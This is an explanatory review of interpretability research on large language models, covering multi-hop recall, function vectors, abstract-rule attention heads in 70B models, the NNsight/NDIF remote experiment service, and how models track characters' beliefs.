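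The inversion may be partly noise. An accidental mention of the right entity can only lower the layer at which that entity first appears, and Liu and colleagues note that vectors from shallow layers sometimes produce random text about common entities such as countries. When they removed the 90% of continuations least similar to the questions, the answer's lead on four-hop questions fell from 1.4 layers to 0.2. With a second filter, applied question by question, the lead was 0.8 layers. In GPT-J, on average, the answer to a four-hop question appeared at layer 9.5, after the first bridge at layer 5.4.

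Liu and colleagues propose instead that the early layers recall many related entities at once, including possible final answers, and that attention in later layers extracts the one that answers the question. The last position could then hold a good guess before the model has worked through the steps. To test whether such guesses matter, they corrupted the subject with noise and copied single activations from that run into a clean one. In GPT-J, early activations at the last few positions affected the answer more than those at the subject, especially on longer questions. In Llama 3 8B, the effect was much weaker at the last positions than at the subject. The early guess seems to matter less in the stronger model, though two models are too few to show a trend.

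Back-patching cannot decide between the two accounts, because both predict that some patches will work. On the sequential view, back-patching lets the model look up Lennon's spouse in layers that store the fact. Liu and colleagues argue that it raises the chance of recalling the answer early.

The clearest evidence for separate steps comes from a very small model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 40,000 invented facts and many two-hop combinations of them. The model had formed the bridge by layer 5 and completed the second hop in later layers. Late in training, it still answered correctly when the researchers replaced the bridge's vector with one for the same entity from a different fact.

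This model failed whenever the second hop used a fact it had seen only on its own, never as the second half of a combination. During training on single facts, the lower layers looked up the answer, so the upper layers learned only to output it. Making the upper four layers share their weights with the lower four raised accuracy on these questions from near chance to 97% when the first fact had appeared in combinations, and to 84% when neither fact had. This fits the idea behind back-patching, that later layers can lack abilities that earlier layers have.

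However, the question format forced the model to work in sequence. Each question gave the starting entity, then the first relation, then the second, so the model reached the bridge's position before it had read the second relation. The English questions about spouses and performers put both relations before the starting entity, so they don't force an order.

The sequential account therefore describes how models from 6 to 70 billion parameters answer two-hop questions on average, but it doesn't hold for every question. Liu and colleagues lacked the computing power to test a 70B model. Computing the averages for LLaMA 3 70B in *Hopping Too Late* already involved finding the first readable layer in each case, so counting the questions in which the answer became readable before the bridge would not require a new experiment.

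## Learning a task from examples: function vectors and abstract rules in 70B models

The questions about spouses and performers stated what the model had to find, but a model can also infer a task from examples. Given "hot: cold, wet: dry, big:", most large models continue with "small", although nothing in the prompt mentions opposites. Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model learns the task from the prompt without any change to its weights.

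### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism behind in-context learning is the induction head, which researchers described in 2021 and 2022, largely from work on small models. It continues a sequence by copying. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later reaches "Ada" again. An earlier head has recorded, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head attends to the position whose record matches the current token, "Ada". That position holds "Lovelace", so the head raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next token. Researchers identify induction heads by giving the model a random sequence followed by a copy of it, and measuring how strongly each head attends from each token in the copy to the token that followed its first occurrence.

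Literal copying cannot explain the example with opposites, because "big" has not appeared before and "small" is not in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that induction heads may also match patterns more loosely and abstractly. Experiments on a 70B model suggest that a different set of heads does this.

### Building a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that tell the model which task the examples demonstrate. They used activation patching as follows:

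1. Run the model on 100 prompts, each with ten correct examples of one task and a new word to answer. Average each attention head's output at the last token.
2. Corrupt some other prompts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that "hot" might go with "dry". The examples no longer show a consistent task, and the right answer to the new word becomes less probable.
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, but replace one head's output at the last token with its average from step 1. Record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
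4. Do this for every head on 25 corrupted prompts per task, average the results over all tasks, and rank the heads.
5. Take the highest-ranked heads and add up their average outputs on one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.
6. Give the model a new word with no examples, and add the function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

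In symbols, the function vector for task $t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

where $\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on that task, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of top heads, which is the same for every task. Adding up heads from different layers makes sense because they all write to the same residual stream.

Unlike the activations copied in the lying experiment, these averages can't hold the answer to the particular word in the test, because the 100 prompts ask about many different words. (They could still favour one answer in tasks with very few possible answers, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative.)

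However, step 3 tests only whether a head's output helps to restore the answer, not whether the model needs that head.

### Results from GPT-J to Llama 2 70B

The main results cover six tasks: giving opposites, capitalizing words, naming capital cities, translating into French, and forming past tenses and plurals. The table shows average accuracy with and without the function vector.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled, with vector | No examples | No examples, with vector |
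| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The test included only words that the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples, so adding one vector restored about five sixths (83.8%) of what Llama 2 70B could do with examples. On 34 further tasks, again with no examples in the prompt, adding the vector gave 74.2% accuracy in Llama 2 70B and 46.1% in GPT-J.

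The better result at 70B may not be due to size. GPT-NeoX has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-J and did no better. Llama 2 was also trained on about two trillion tokens, compared with less than half a trillion for the other two. Comparing Llama 2 models of different sizes is fairer, and Todd and colleagues report consistent results across them, with the strongest effects in the largest models.

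In Llama 2 70B, the vector works well in the early and middle layers, but its effect drops sharply after layer 48 of 80. The 13B version has a similar drop at around layer 20 to 25 of 40. The vector probably sets off a computation that later layers carry out, so it fails when too few layers remain. If it only raised the scores of certain words, it should work just as well near the output.

Opposites also show that the model must do more than add a fixed offset between words. If adding the vector $v$ turned the representation of each word directly into that of its opposite, then big $+\,v$ = small and small $+\,v$ = big, which is possible only if $v = 0$.

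Todd and colleagues also tested whether a function vector is just a list of likely answers. Multiplying the vector by the model's final matrix often gives plausible answers, such as Moscow, Bangkok and Paris for the capitals task. The team then built artificial vectors that favoured the same words. In a smaller model, the real vector for opposites gave 48.2% accuracy, while an artificial one that matched its top 100 words gave 4.8% and one that matched it across the whole vocabulary gave 39.6%. For capitals, matching the top 100 words gave 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the real vector, so for some tasks a good part of the effect may come from favouring the right kind of word.

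### How many heads

It is tempting to read the number of heads in each function vector as a measure of how localized in-context learning is.

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads summed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 | 2.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,600 | 50 | 3.1% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5,120 | 100 | 2.0% |

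The share is nearly constant because the team scaled the number of heads roughly in proportion to the total. They started from GPT-J, where they varied the number and found that accuracy on most tasks leveled off at around ten heads. The table therefore shows that 100 heads are enough in Llama 2 70B, but fewer might also be enough. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) based its numbers on the original study's, using from 16 heads for 4B models to 80 for a 27B model.

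### A test on 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well function vectors work in models beyond those in the original study. It used up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. The largest were three Llama models of 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2 72B. The tasks covered opposites, past tenses, capital cities, and translation to and from English, with 50 test words per task.

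They also tested task vectors, a related method that does not select heads. It saves the whole residual stream at the last token of a prompt with examples, then writes it over the residual stream of a prompt without examples.

The table shows the share of model and task combinations in which a vector recovered at least a given fraction of the model's own accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | All of it |
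| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

With the default settings, function vectors recovered at least half of the accuracy in fewer than half of the combinations. At the largest size, these defaults differed slightly from the original ones because the team summed at most 64 heads instead of 100. Even the default row uses whichever layer worked best.

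The figures in the second row are optimistic, as the researchers acknowledge, because each is the best result over eight numbers of heads, eight strengths and every layer. An 80-layer model has up to 5,120 such settings, compared with 2,048 for a 32-layer model. Like back-patching, this search therefore gives deeper models more chances to succeed by luck.

Neither size nor model family clearly explains which combinations failed. Da Silva and colleagues found almost no pattern in how well function vectors worked, except that translation out of English was difficult in many models. Differences in the number of layers and heads, vocabulary size, context length and several other design features did not account for the variation. One of their main examples of unreliable behaviour is a large model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

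Task vectors may work better in larger models, since they worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with 13 billion parameters or more. On average, additional training after pretraining improved results with function vectors and worsened them with task vectors.

Function vectors seem to work less well in Google's Gemma models than in other model families. They did especially badly in Gemma 2 27B, though better in some smaller Gemma models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that the method did not work on prompts without examples in any of the newer Gemma 3 models tested. The differences may come from the training data, but Da Silva and colleagues could not separate the causes because each family uses its own data and training procedure.

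The study also gives better evidence about localization than the original head counts do. On the capitals task, GPT-J nearly reached its best accuracy with just two heads. Mistral-v0.3 7B, which is about the same size, did not improve until the vector included 128 of its 1,024 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Adding more heads usually makes the vector longer, so some of this may be due to strength, although the researchers also varied strength separately.

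The best number of heads also depended on the task. Translation into English worked best with few heads, while translation out of English improved when the vector included 64 or 128. In GPT-J, a few heads mattered for every task, but in Llama-3.1-8B the important heads varied by task. These results all compare small models or average over many sizes, and they show that two models of similar size can differ greatly in how concentrated the same ability is. A difference between one small model and one 70B model is therefore weak evidence that size matters.

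### Abstract rules in Llama-3.1-70B

A function vector can make a model perform a task, but it doesn't explain how the model infers the task from the examples. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation for a very simple kind of task in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They mainly studied Llama-3.1-70B, then repeated the central experiment on 12 other models.

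Each example consists of three tokens that follow one of two rules. Under the ABA rule, the third token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. The tokens are random, so the model cannot rely on any association between them. After two complete examples, the model has to finish a third. Llama-3.1-70B did so correctly 95% of the time.

The team proposed that three kinds of attention head do this in sequence:

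| Heads | Layers | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol abstraction heads | Early | At the last item of each complete example, find the earlier item it repeats and record its role, A or B |
| Symbolic induction heads | Middle | At the end of the prompt, use the earlier examples to predict the role of the next item |
| Retrieval heads | Late | At the end of the prompt, look up which token has that role in the unfinished example and copy it |

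The second stage resembles ordinary induction, except that it continues a sequence of roles instead of a sequence of tokens.

### Separating the rule from the answer

To test this, the team needed patches that would transfer the rule without transferring the answer. Their solution was to write prompts with different rules but the same answer. Here is a version with ordinary words and one complete example instead of two:

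| Prompt | Rule | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pen cup pen, hat fig … | ABA | hat |
| cup pen pen, fig hat … | ABB | hat |
| pen cup pen, fig hat … | ABA | fig |

Suppose the researcher copies a head's output from the second prompt into the first. If the head carries the answer, nothing should change, because the answer is "hat" in both. If it carries the rule, the model should now repeat the second word of the unfinished example, "fig". If the researcher instead copies from the third prompt, which has the same rule as the first, only a head that carries the answer should change the model's answer to "fig".

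The causal mediation score measures how far a patch moves the model towards the expected new answer:

$$s = \big(f(c^*)[y^*] - f(c^*)[y]\big) - \big(f(c)[y^*] - f(c)[y]\big)$$

Here $f(c)[y]$ is the logit of the original answer $y$ in the original run $c$, $c^*$ is the patched run, and $y^*$ is the answer expected after the patch. With invented numbers, if the logit of "fig" is 4.0 below that of "hat" before the patch and 3.2 below it afterwards, the score is 0.8. The model would still output "hat", so a positive score does not mean that a single head can change the answer.

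With 5,120 heads, some will score above zero by chance. To set a threshold, the team randomly swapped the patched and unpatched values 5,000 times and found the score that any head in the model would exceed by chance less than 5% of the time. Relatively few heads scored above this threshold.

The heads that passed were in the predicted layers and attended to the predicted positions. Patches that changed the rule had an effect mainly at the last item of each example in the early layers, and at the end of the prompt in the middle layers. Patches that changed the word had an effect in still later layers, also at the end of the prompt. Attention was more focused at the second example than at the first, which suggests that the early heads themselves work better after an earlier example.

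The first two kinds of head represent roles in an only partly abstract way. Their outputs retain some information about the particular tokens, but a classifier trained to tell the two rules apart on one set of tokens was over 98% accurate on entirely different tokens.

Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that language models develop their own form of symbol processing. A more modest description in terms of position fits the main task equally well, because "role A" and "role B" are the first and second positions in the example. In a further test with four-item rules such as AABA and ABCB, the queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads matched an item's position in its example better than they matched the role of the preceding item. Similarly, the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla rely partly on an option's place in the list.

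### Removing the heads

The patches show that these heads can change the answer. To test whether the right answer depends on them, the team removed heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring. For each of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As controls, they either removed the lowest-scoring head in the same layer in place of each high-scoring one, or removed heads at random. In both controls, they had to remove almost all the heads in the model before the probability fell to zero.

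The contrast is clearer than in most ablation experiments on models of this size. Later components evidently did not make up for the loss. However, the experiment cannot show how specialized the heads are, because it measured only this task, and the heads with the lowest scores may contribute little to any task.

### Induction heads, function vectors and symbolic heads

The symbolic induction heads differed from ordinary induction heads. Across all heads in Llama-3.1-70B, the causal score for symbolic induction had a correlation of only 0.11 with the standard measure of literal copying, which is evidence against one set of heads doing both the literal and the abstract matching.

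The symbolic induction heads overlap much more with the heads that make up function vectors. Yang and colleagues scored every head by the method of Todd and colleagues and found a correlation of 0.86 with the symbolic induction scores. They conclude that these are essentially the same heads. If so, the ablation results show that the model needs these heads, whereas the original work on function vectors showed only that it responds to them. But both scores came from the ABA and ABB prompts, so the overlap may be smaller for tasks like translation.

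The function vector also seems to start forming earlier than the end of the prompt. When the team calculated the same score at the last item of each example, it correlated with symbol abstraction (0.47) but hardly at all with symbolic induction (0.06). They suggest that the early heads work out the task within each example and the middle heads then combine the results.

Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* followed the three stages in three model families as the number of examples increased. The circuit was detectable and functional well before the models became accurate, and the causal contribution of individual heads increased up to eightfold between one example and ten. Patching activations between runs with different numbers of examples raised accuracy from 17% to 88% on prompts with one example, and from 1% to 56% on prompts with none. With no examples,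 adding a function vector at a suitable strength raised accuracy to as much as 86%, largely replacing the induction stage. This is more direct evidence than a correlation that function vectors and the induction stage are closely related.

### Which stages smaller models have

Yang and colleagues tested 13 models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 72B. With ten examples, every model outside the GPT-2 family solved the task almost perfectly and had significant heads of all three kinds, in the same order across the layers. The smallest of these was Gemma-2 2B, so the mechanism does not require anything close to 70 billion parameters.

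The four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, did poorly on the task. They had heads that passed the tests for the second and third stages, but very few symbol abstraction heads for the ABA rule and none for ABB. These models therefore seem to lack the first step, which turns tokens into roles. Yang and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may appear only above a certain scale of model or training data. Their results can't separate the effects of the two, because GPT-2 is by far the oldest of the four families and its largest version is only slightly smaller than Gemma-2 2B.

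The Gemma results also show that having these heads does not guarantee a usable function vector. Gemma-2 27B has all three kinds and solves the task, but function vectors worked especially badly in it when Da Silva and colleagues tested them on words and translations.

### Whether the same heads serve other tasks

Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis in Llama-3.1-70B on two harder kinds of problem. In letter-string analogies, the prompt shows [i j k] becoming [i j l], and the model has to change another group of letters in the same way. In verbal analogies, the model has to work out from examples whether to give a synonym or an antonym. The prompts again came in pairs with the same answer but different rules. For example, "idle" is the answer both when the model has to give a synonym of "lazy" and when it has to give an antonym of "energetic".

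The team found the three stages in both, but not always the same heads. Head scores on the ABA and ABB task correlated moderately to highly with those on letter strings. Scores on verbal analogies had low or even negative correlations with those on the other tasks, as did scores on synonyms with those on antonyms. The sequence of stages therefore carries over between tasks more reliably than the individual heads do, and a list of important heads from one task may be of little use for another, even within the same 70B model.

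## Running experiments on a model hosted elsewhere: NNsight and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Experiments like those on Llama-3.1-70B need a computer that can hold the whole model in memory. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 GB, and one with 405 billion takes up about 810 GB. The large GPUs in many research clusters have 80 GB of memory each.

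| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 8 bits | 80 GB GPUs needed at 16 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 11 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 671 GB | 17 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | about 1 trillion | about 2,000 GB | about 1,000 GB | 25 |

These figures leave out activations. Saving the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B at every layer for a 100-token prompt takes another 131 MB, and doing so for 10,000 prompts takes 1.3 TB.

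A typical server has eight GPUs, so the 405B model needs at least two servers if each GPU has 80 GB of memory. The researcher then has to split the model between them and adapt the experiment to the split model. Some teams, such as Liu and colleagues, can't even run a 70B model.

With remote execution, a researcher instead sends an experiment's code to a server that already holds the model. Northeastern University runs a free service for this, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Users write their experiments with NNsight, an open-source Python library from the same team. The US National Science Foundation funded the project with $9 million, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NCSA is the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois that supplies the hardware.

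### Which models researchers study

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open models to find out how far research lagged behind the available models. The survey drew the papers from the citations of a 2024 review article and recorded the largest model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that score below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Few open models did much better at the start of that period, but many researchers kept using weak models after stronger ones came out.

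MMLU scores measure this gap only roughly. Some recent 4B models score above 70%, so a new paper on one of them would count as work on a capable model. The survey also estimated missing scores using those of similarly sized models. Its comparison of model sizes avoids these problems. In 2019 and 2020, the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the surveyed papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

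Nobody seems to have published a newer count. A 2026 conference poster on the service, *NDIF*, still cites a survey of 184 papers.

### From a block of code to a run on the server

Researchers usually intervene on a model through hooks, small functions that the software calls whenever the model reaches a chosen layer. A hook can read or change that layer's output, but it has to run on the same machine as the model. NNsight removes this requirement. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, a remote experiment goes through these steps:

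1. The researcher's computer loads an outline of the model, with the names and shapes of its parts but no weights.
2. Inside a marked block of code, called a tracing context, the researcher writes ordinary Python as if every activation were already available.
3. NNsight doesn't run these lines. It records them as a graph of operations, with links for each value that the experiment reads from the model and each value that it writes back.
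4. The library converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, where it joins a queue for the chosen model.
5. The server runs the model and carries out each recorded operation when the run reaches the right point.
6. The researcher's computer downloads the values that the code marked for saving. The server discards everything else.

For a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, the server splits the weights across GPUs and sends each GPU the full graph. When the experiment reads an activation that is spread over several GPUs, the server gathers the slices into one complete vector, applies the researcher's operations and splits the result again. The researcher can therefore write the same code whether the model runs on one GPU or sixteen.

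Back-patching, which feeds a late layer's output into an earlier layer, needs a second run because the combined graph of model and experiment can't contain a loop.

NDIF has since replaced the graph. In the current design, according to NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, the library extracts the researcher's code and runs it alongside the model. When the code reads an activation, it pauses until the model has computed it, then continues with the actual values. Ordinary Python conditions now work, so an experiment can, for example, ablate a layer only if its output exceeds some threshold. The code must access layers in the order the model runs them. If it accesses layer 5 and then layer 2, the run fails because layer 2 has already finished.

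### A patching experiment in practice

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patch activations from a prompt about the Colosseum into one about the Louvre in Llama-3.1-8B. Their code runs both prompts in one batch. At one early layer, it copies the residual stream from the last token of "Colosseum" to the last token of "Louvre", which changes the model's answer to the Louvre prompt from "Paris" to "Rome".

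The patch is a single line of code. The researcher adds `remote=True` to run it on NDIF, and changes the model name and layer number to run it on a 70B model. NDIF's *The Fabric* recommends developing a method on a small local model and then sending the same code to a large one.

A researcher can also combine several runs into one request, called a session. In an example from the NDIF guide, the first run processes "Megan Rapinoe plays the sport of" and keeps one activation. A second run gets the model's normal answer for Shaquille O'Neal, and a third repeats the O'Neal prompt with Rapinoe's activation patched in. The request waits in the queue only once. The activation stays on the server, which returns only the two predicted tokens.

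The size of the download depends heavily on what the researcher saves. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so the full logits for a 100-token prompt come to about 12.8 million numbers, while a logit difference computed on the server is a single number.

### How users share one copy

NDIF loads one copy of a model and lets many people experiment on it. One user's ablation must not affect the next user's results, so edits apply only to activations during that user's run. NNsight attaches its hooks when a request starts and removes them when it ends. Users can't change the stored weights either, because experiments that modify parameters run on a copy. NDIF also checks that each user has the developer's permission to use the model, which matters for models like Llama that require people to accept a licence.

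Running strangers' code on a shared server is a security risk. The original graph limited this risk by allowing only operations that NNsight recognized. The current version of NNsight accepts ordinary Python, and NDIF's documentation now has a section on a whitelist of Python modules, which presumably restricts what remote code can use.

In the 2024 system, users shared a model that stayed loaded on the server, which ran their requests one at a time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues simulated up to 100 simultaneous users of Llama-3.1-8B, each requesting the output of one random layer. The median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users, and waiting times became less predictable. They planned to process several users' requests in one batch, which should shorten the queue.

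### How much time it saves

The team timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences from the repeated-names task, first on their own GPU cluster and then through NDIF. They used Llama 3.1 and OPT, an older family of open models from Meta. Times are in seconds.

| Model | Cluster, loading | Cluster, patching | NDIF, setup | NDIF, patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT 125M | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
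| OPT 1.3B | 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| OPT 13B | 6.0 | 0.43 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Patching took longer through NDIF than locally at every model size, with communication adding 0.3 to 0.6 seconds for OPT models up to 30B and 0.85 seconds at 66B. NDIF was faster only when the time to load the model is included. On that basis it was already faster at 1.3 billion parameters, although Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues conclude that remote execution is faster from about 3 billion.

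A long experiment therefore cancels the time saved by not loading the model. With Llama 3.1 70B, skipping the loading saves about 43 seconds, but each remote run takes 0.4 seconds longer, so the total times are equal after roughly 110 runs. Patching each of the 5,120 heads once would take about 2.8 hours on the cluster and 3.4 hours through NDIF, if every patch were a separate request and nobody else were in the queue. Sessions should reduce the difference. The main advantage of NDIF is that the researcher doesn't need the GPUs.

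Patching every component separately is slow whether the model runs locally or remotely. NNsight can also compute gradients remotely, and the paper includes code for attribution patching, a faster alternative.

### Petals and Garçon

Two earlier systems also let researchers experiment on models hosted elsewhere. One, Petals, spreads a model over many volunteers' computers, each of which runs a few layers. To intervene, a researcher has the network send the residual stream at some layer to their own computer, changes it there and sends it back for the remaining layers. This is safe because the researcher's code never runs on anyone else's machine, but it moves a lot of data. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, one layer's residual stream in a 70B model is about 10 MB. At 60 MB per second, the round trip takes about a third of a second per edited layer.

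Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared private installations of Petals and NDIF on the same server, over a connection of that speed. The two systems took about the same time to run a model without interventions, but NDIF was much faster at patching because it changed the activations and computed the logit difference on the server. This difference follows fairly directly from the two designs, and a faster network would shrink it.

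Garçon is Anthropic's internal system for inspecting large models on a remote cluster. It lets researchers attach arbitrary code to the model, which is flexible but makes sharing a copy unsafe, so each user needs their own. A company can provide separate copies for its own staff, but a public service would need another 810 GB of GPU memory for every person studying Llama 3.1 405B.

### The models on offer and what people have done with them

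NDIF first opened Llama 3.1 405B to outside testers in a pilot programme. Researchers have since studied how the model tracks what characters in a story believe, and whether it detects a concept they injected into its activations. According to the 2026 poster *NDIF*, topics studied with the service include theory of mind (reasoning about what others believe), how models encode concepts across languages, and how they process sentences.

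NDIF's home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, reports more than 110 published papers that used NDIF or NNsight. Many may have used NNsight on the researchers' own hardware and on small models, so the number doesn't show how much research on large models NDIF has made possible.

The same page labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 "warm", which presumably means that the first two are ready to run and the server must load the other two first. The hardware consists of one node with eight 141 GB H200 GPUs and six smaller nodes with four 48 GB GPUs each. The large node has about 1,130 GB of GPU memory, which can hold either Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits or DeepSeek R1 at the 8 bits in which its developer released it, but not both at once. Each smaller node can hold one copy of a 70B model.

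Users can also ask NDIF to load other models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator among its featured models. The two largest hosted models are both about two years old. The service makes large models much easier to study, but the models researchers study still lag behind the best ones available, partly because they are older.

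### A European copy

Anyone can install NDIF's software for free, but only people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator can use its hardware. This restriction was one reason for eDIF, a trial of the same system in Germany. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (*eDIF*, 2025) set it up at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences on a server with eight 48 GB GPUs. They chose 16 of 29 applicants. These researchers, based in seven countries, used the system for six weeks in May and June 2025.

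The largest of the main models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained further on outputs from its much larger R1. It used five of the eight GPUs. An 8B model used two, and GPT-2 small used the last one, although its weights fill only about a quarter of a gigabyte. The software couldn't put two models on the same GPU, so most of that GPU's memory went unused.

Demand rose to more than 700 requests in a day near the end of the trial. Activation patching was one of the two most popular methods. Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, and some experiments crashed when a model was spread over several GPUs. Participants also complained that activations downloaded slowly. They rated the system 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use, though 16 selected volunteers with free access are likely to give favorable ratings.

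Heithoff and colleagues also tried the software on a university supercomputer, using eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB each, which held the much larger Llama 4 Maverick. The model code needed few changes. The harder problem was that supercomputers usually run jobs at scheduled times and stop them after a fixed period, while a service like NDIF has to run continuously to handle requests as they arrive.

### Collecting activations from a trillion parameters

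Companies with enough hardware can build their own systems for larger models. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes one for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with about a trillion parameters. To train a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into interpretable features), Goodfire needed the residual stream at one layer for 3 billion tokens of text.

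At 100 tokens per second, the collection would have taken nearly a year. Goodfire therefore modified SGLang, a program for serving models to many customers quickly. Such programs are fast partly because they pack tokens from unrelated texts into one batch and cut long texts into pieces, so the team had to record which text and position each activation came from. The team also copied activations out of GPU memory in the background to avoid delaying the model.

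The modified server processed 14,000 tokens per second on eight GPUs. At that speed the whole job takes about 60 hours, so finishing overnight, as Goodfire reports, requires several groups of eight GPUs. Ten groups, or 80 GPUs, would finish in about six hours. The compressed activations filled about 33 TB. Downloading that much at 60 MB per second would take more than six days, so a project like this has to store its data close to the model.

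Goodfire then steered the model by turning the features up or down as it reasoned about coding problems. The account gives examples but no success rates or comparisons with random directions. It provides good evidence that researchers can intervene on a trillion-parameter model in real time, but little evidence about how the model works.

According to NDIF's *Releases* (2026), NNsight now works with vLLM, another fast program for serving models, including when a model is split over several GPUs.

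### Precision, queues and closed models

To fit a large model on fewer GPUs, a researcher or a service can store its weights at lower precision. At 8 bits, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 405 GB instead of 810 GB and fit on one server with eight 80 GB GPUs. But rounding the weights slightly changes every activation, so an attention head that barely passes a threshold in the 16-bit model might miss it in the 8-bit one. Two studies of the same model may therefore have examined slightly different networks if they used different precisions, and comparisons across sizes are harder to trust if only the largest model was compressed.

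Queues affect which experiments are practical on a shared service. A few hundred patches on Llama 3.1 405B are a reasonable request, but a sweep over every head and position, repeated for many prompts, would occupy the machine for days. Researchers who rely on the service have good reason to choose coarser patches and fewer prompts, which makes their conclusions about localization less precise.

Researchers can't use NDIF to study the leading commercial models, because their developers don't release the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could offer similar access without giving its weights away, since researchers would send their experiments to the company and get back only selected results. The company would still have to trust its restrictions on those results, because activations and gradients reveal much more about a model than its text does. For now, causal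 experiments inside models like Claude depend on the companies that own them.

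## Tracking what characters believe: one mechanism at 14, 70 and 405 billion parameters

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models keep track of what different characters in a story know. The researchers worked out an explanation in Llama-3-70B-Instruct and repeated the main experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 405B, using NDIF to run the patching experiments on the 405B model. They report the same mechanism in all three models. The evidence is most detailed at 70 billion parameters.

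### Stories about two drinks

In psychologists' classic test of theory of mind, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child passes the test by saying that Sally will look in the basket.

Prakash and colleagues wrote simpler stories so they could change one detail at a time. In one, shortened here, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model should answer "coffee" when asked what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" when asked what she believes the bottle contains. Under the rules in the prompt, a character knows only about actions they took or observed. Other stories also specify who can observe whom. If Bob can observe Carla, he knows about the coffee too.

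Unlike Sally, no character in these stories has a false belief. Each character either knows what a container holds or doesn't, so the experiments study how models track who knows what, and only indirectly how they handle beliefs that conflict with reality.

The team tested 15 models, including these:

| Model | Correct, no observing | Correct, with observing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 95% | 72% |
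| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 72% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 39% |
| OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | 81% | 68% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 95% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 88% | 97% |

Only the three models chosen for the study scored above 80% on both kinds of story. The 7B Qwen model beat models four times as large, so size isn't the only factor. Instruction training also matters, since the 14B Qwen model without it scored 43% on the stories that involve observing.

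### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

In the team's explanation, the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are first, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are second. Other words in the same positions would get the same IDs. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads partly rely on a similar "Nth item" signal. Ordering IDs are also closely related to the binding IDs that *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* reports in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model.

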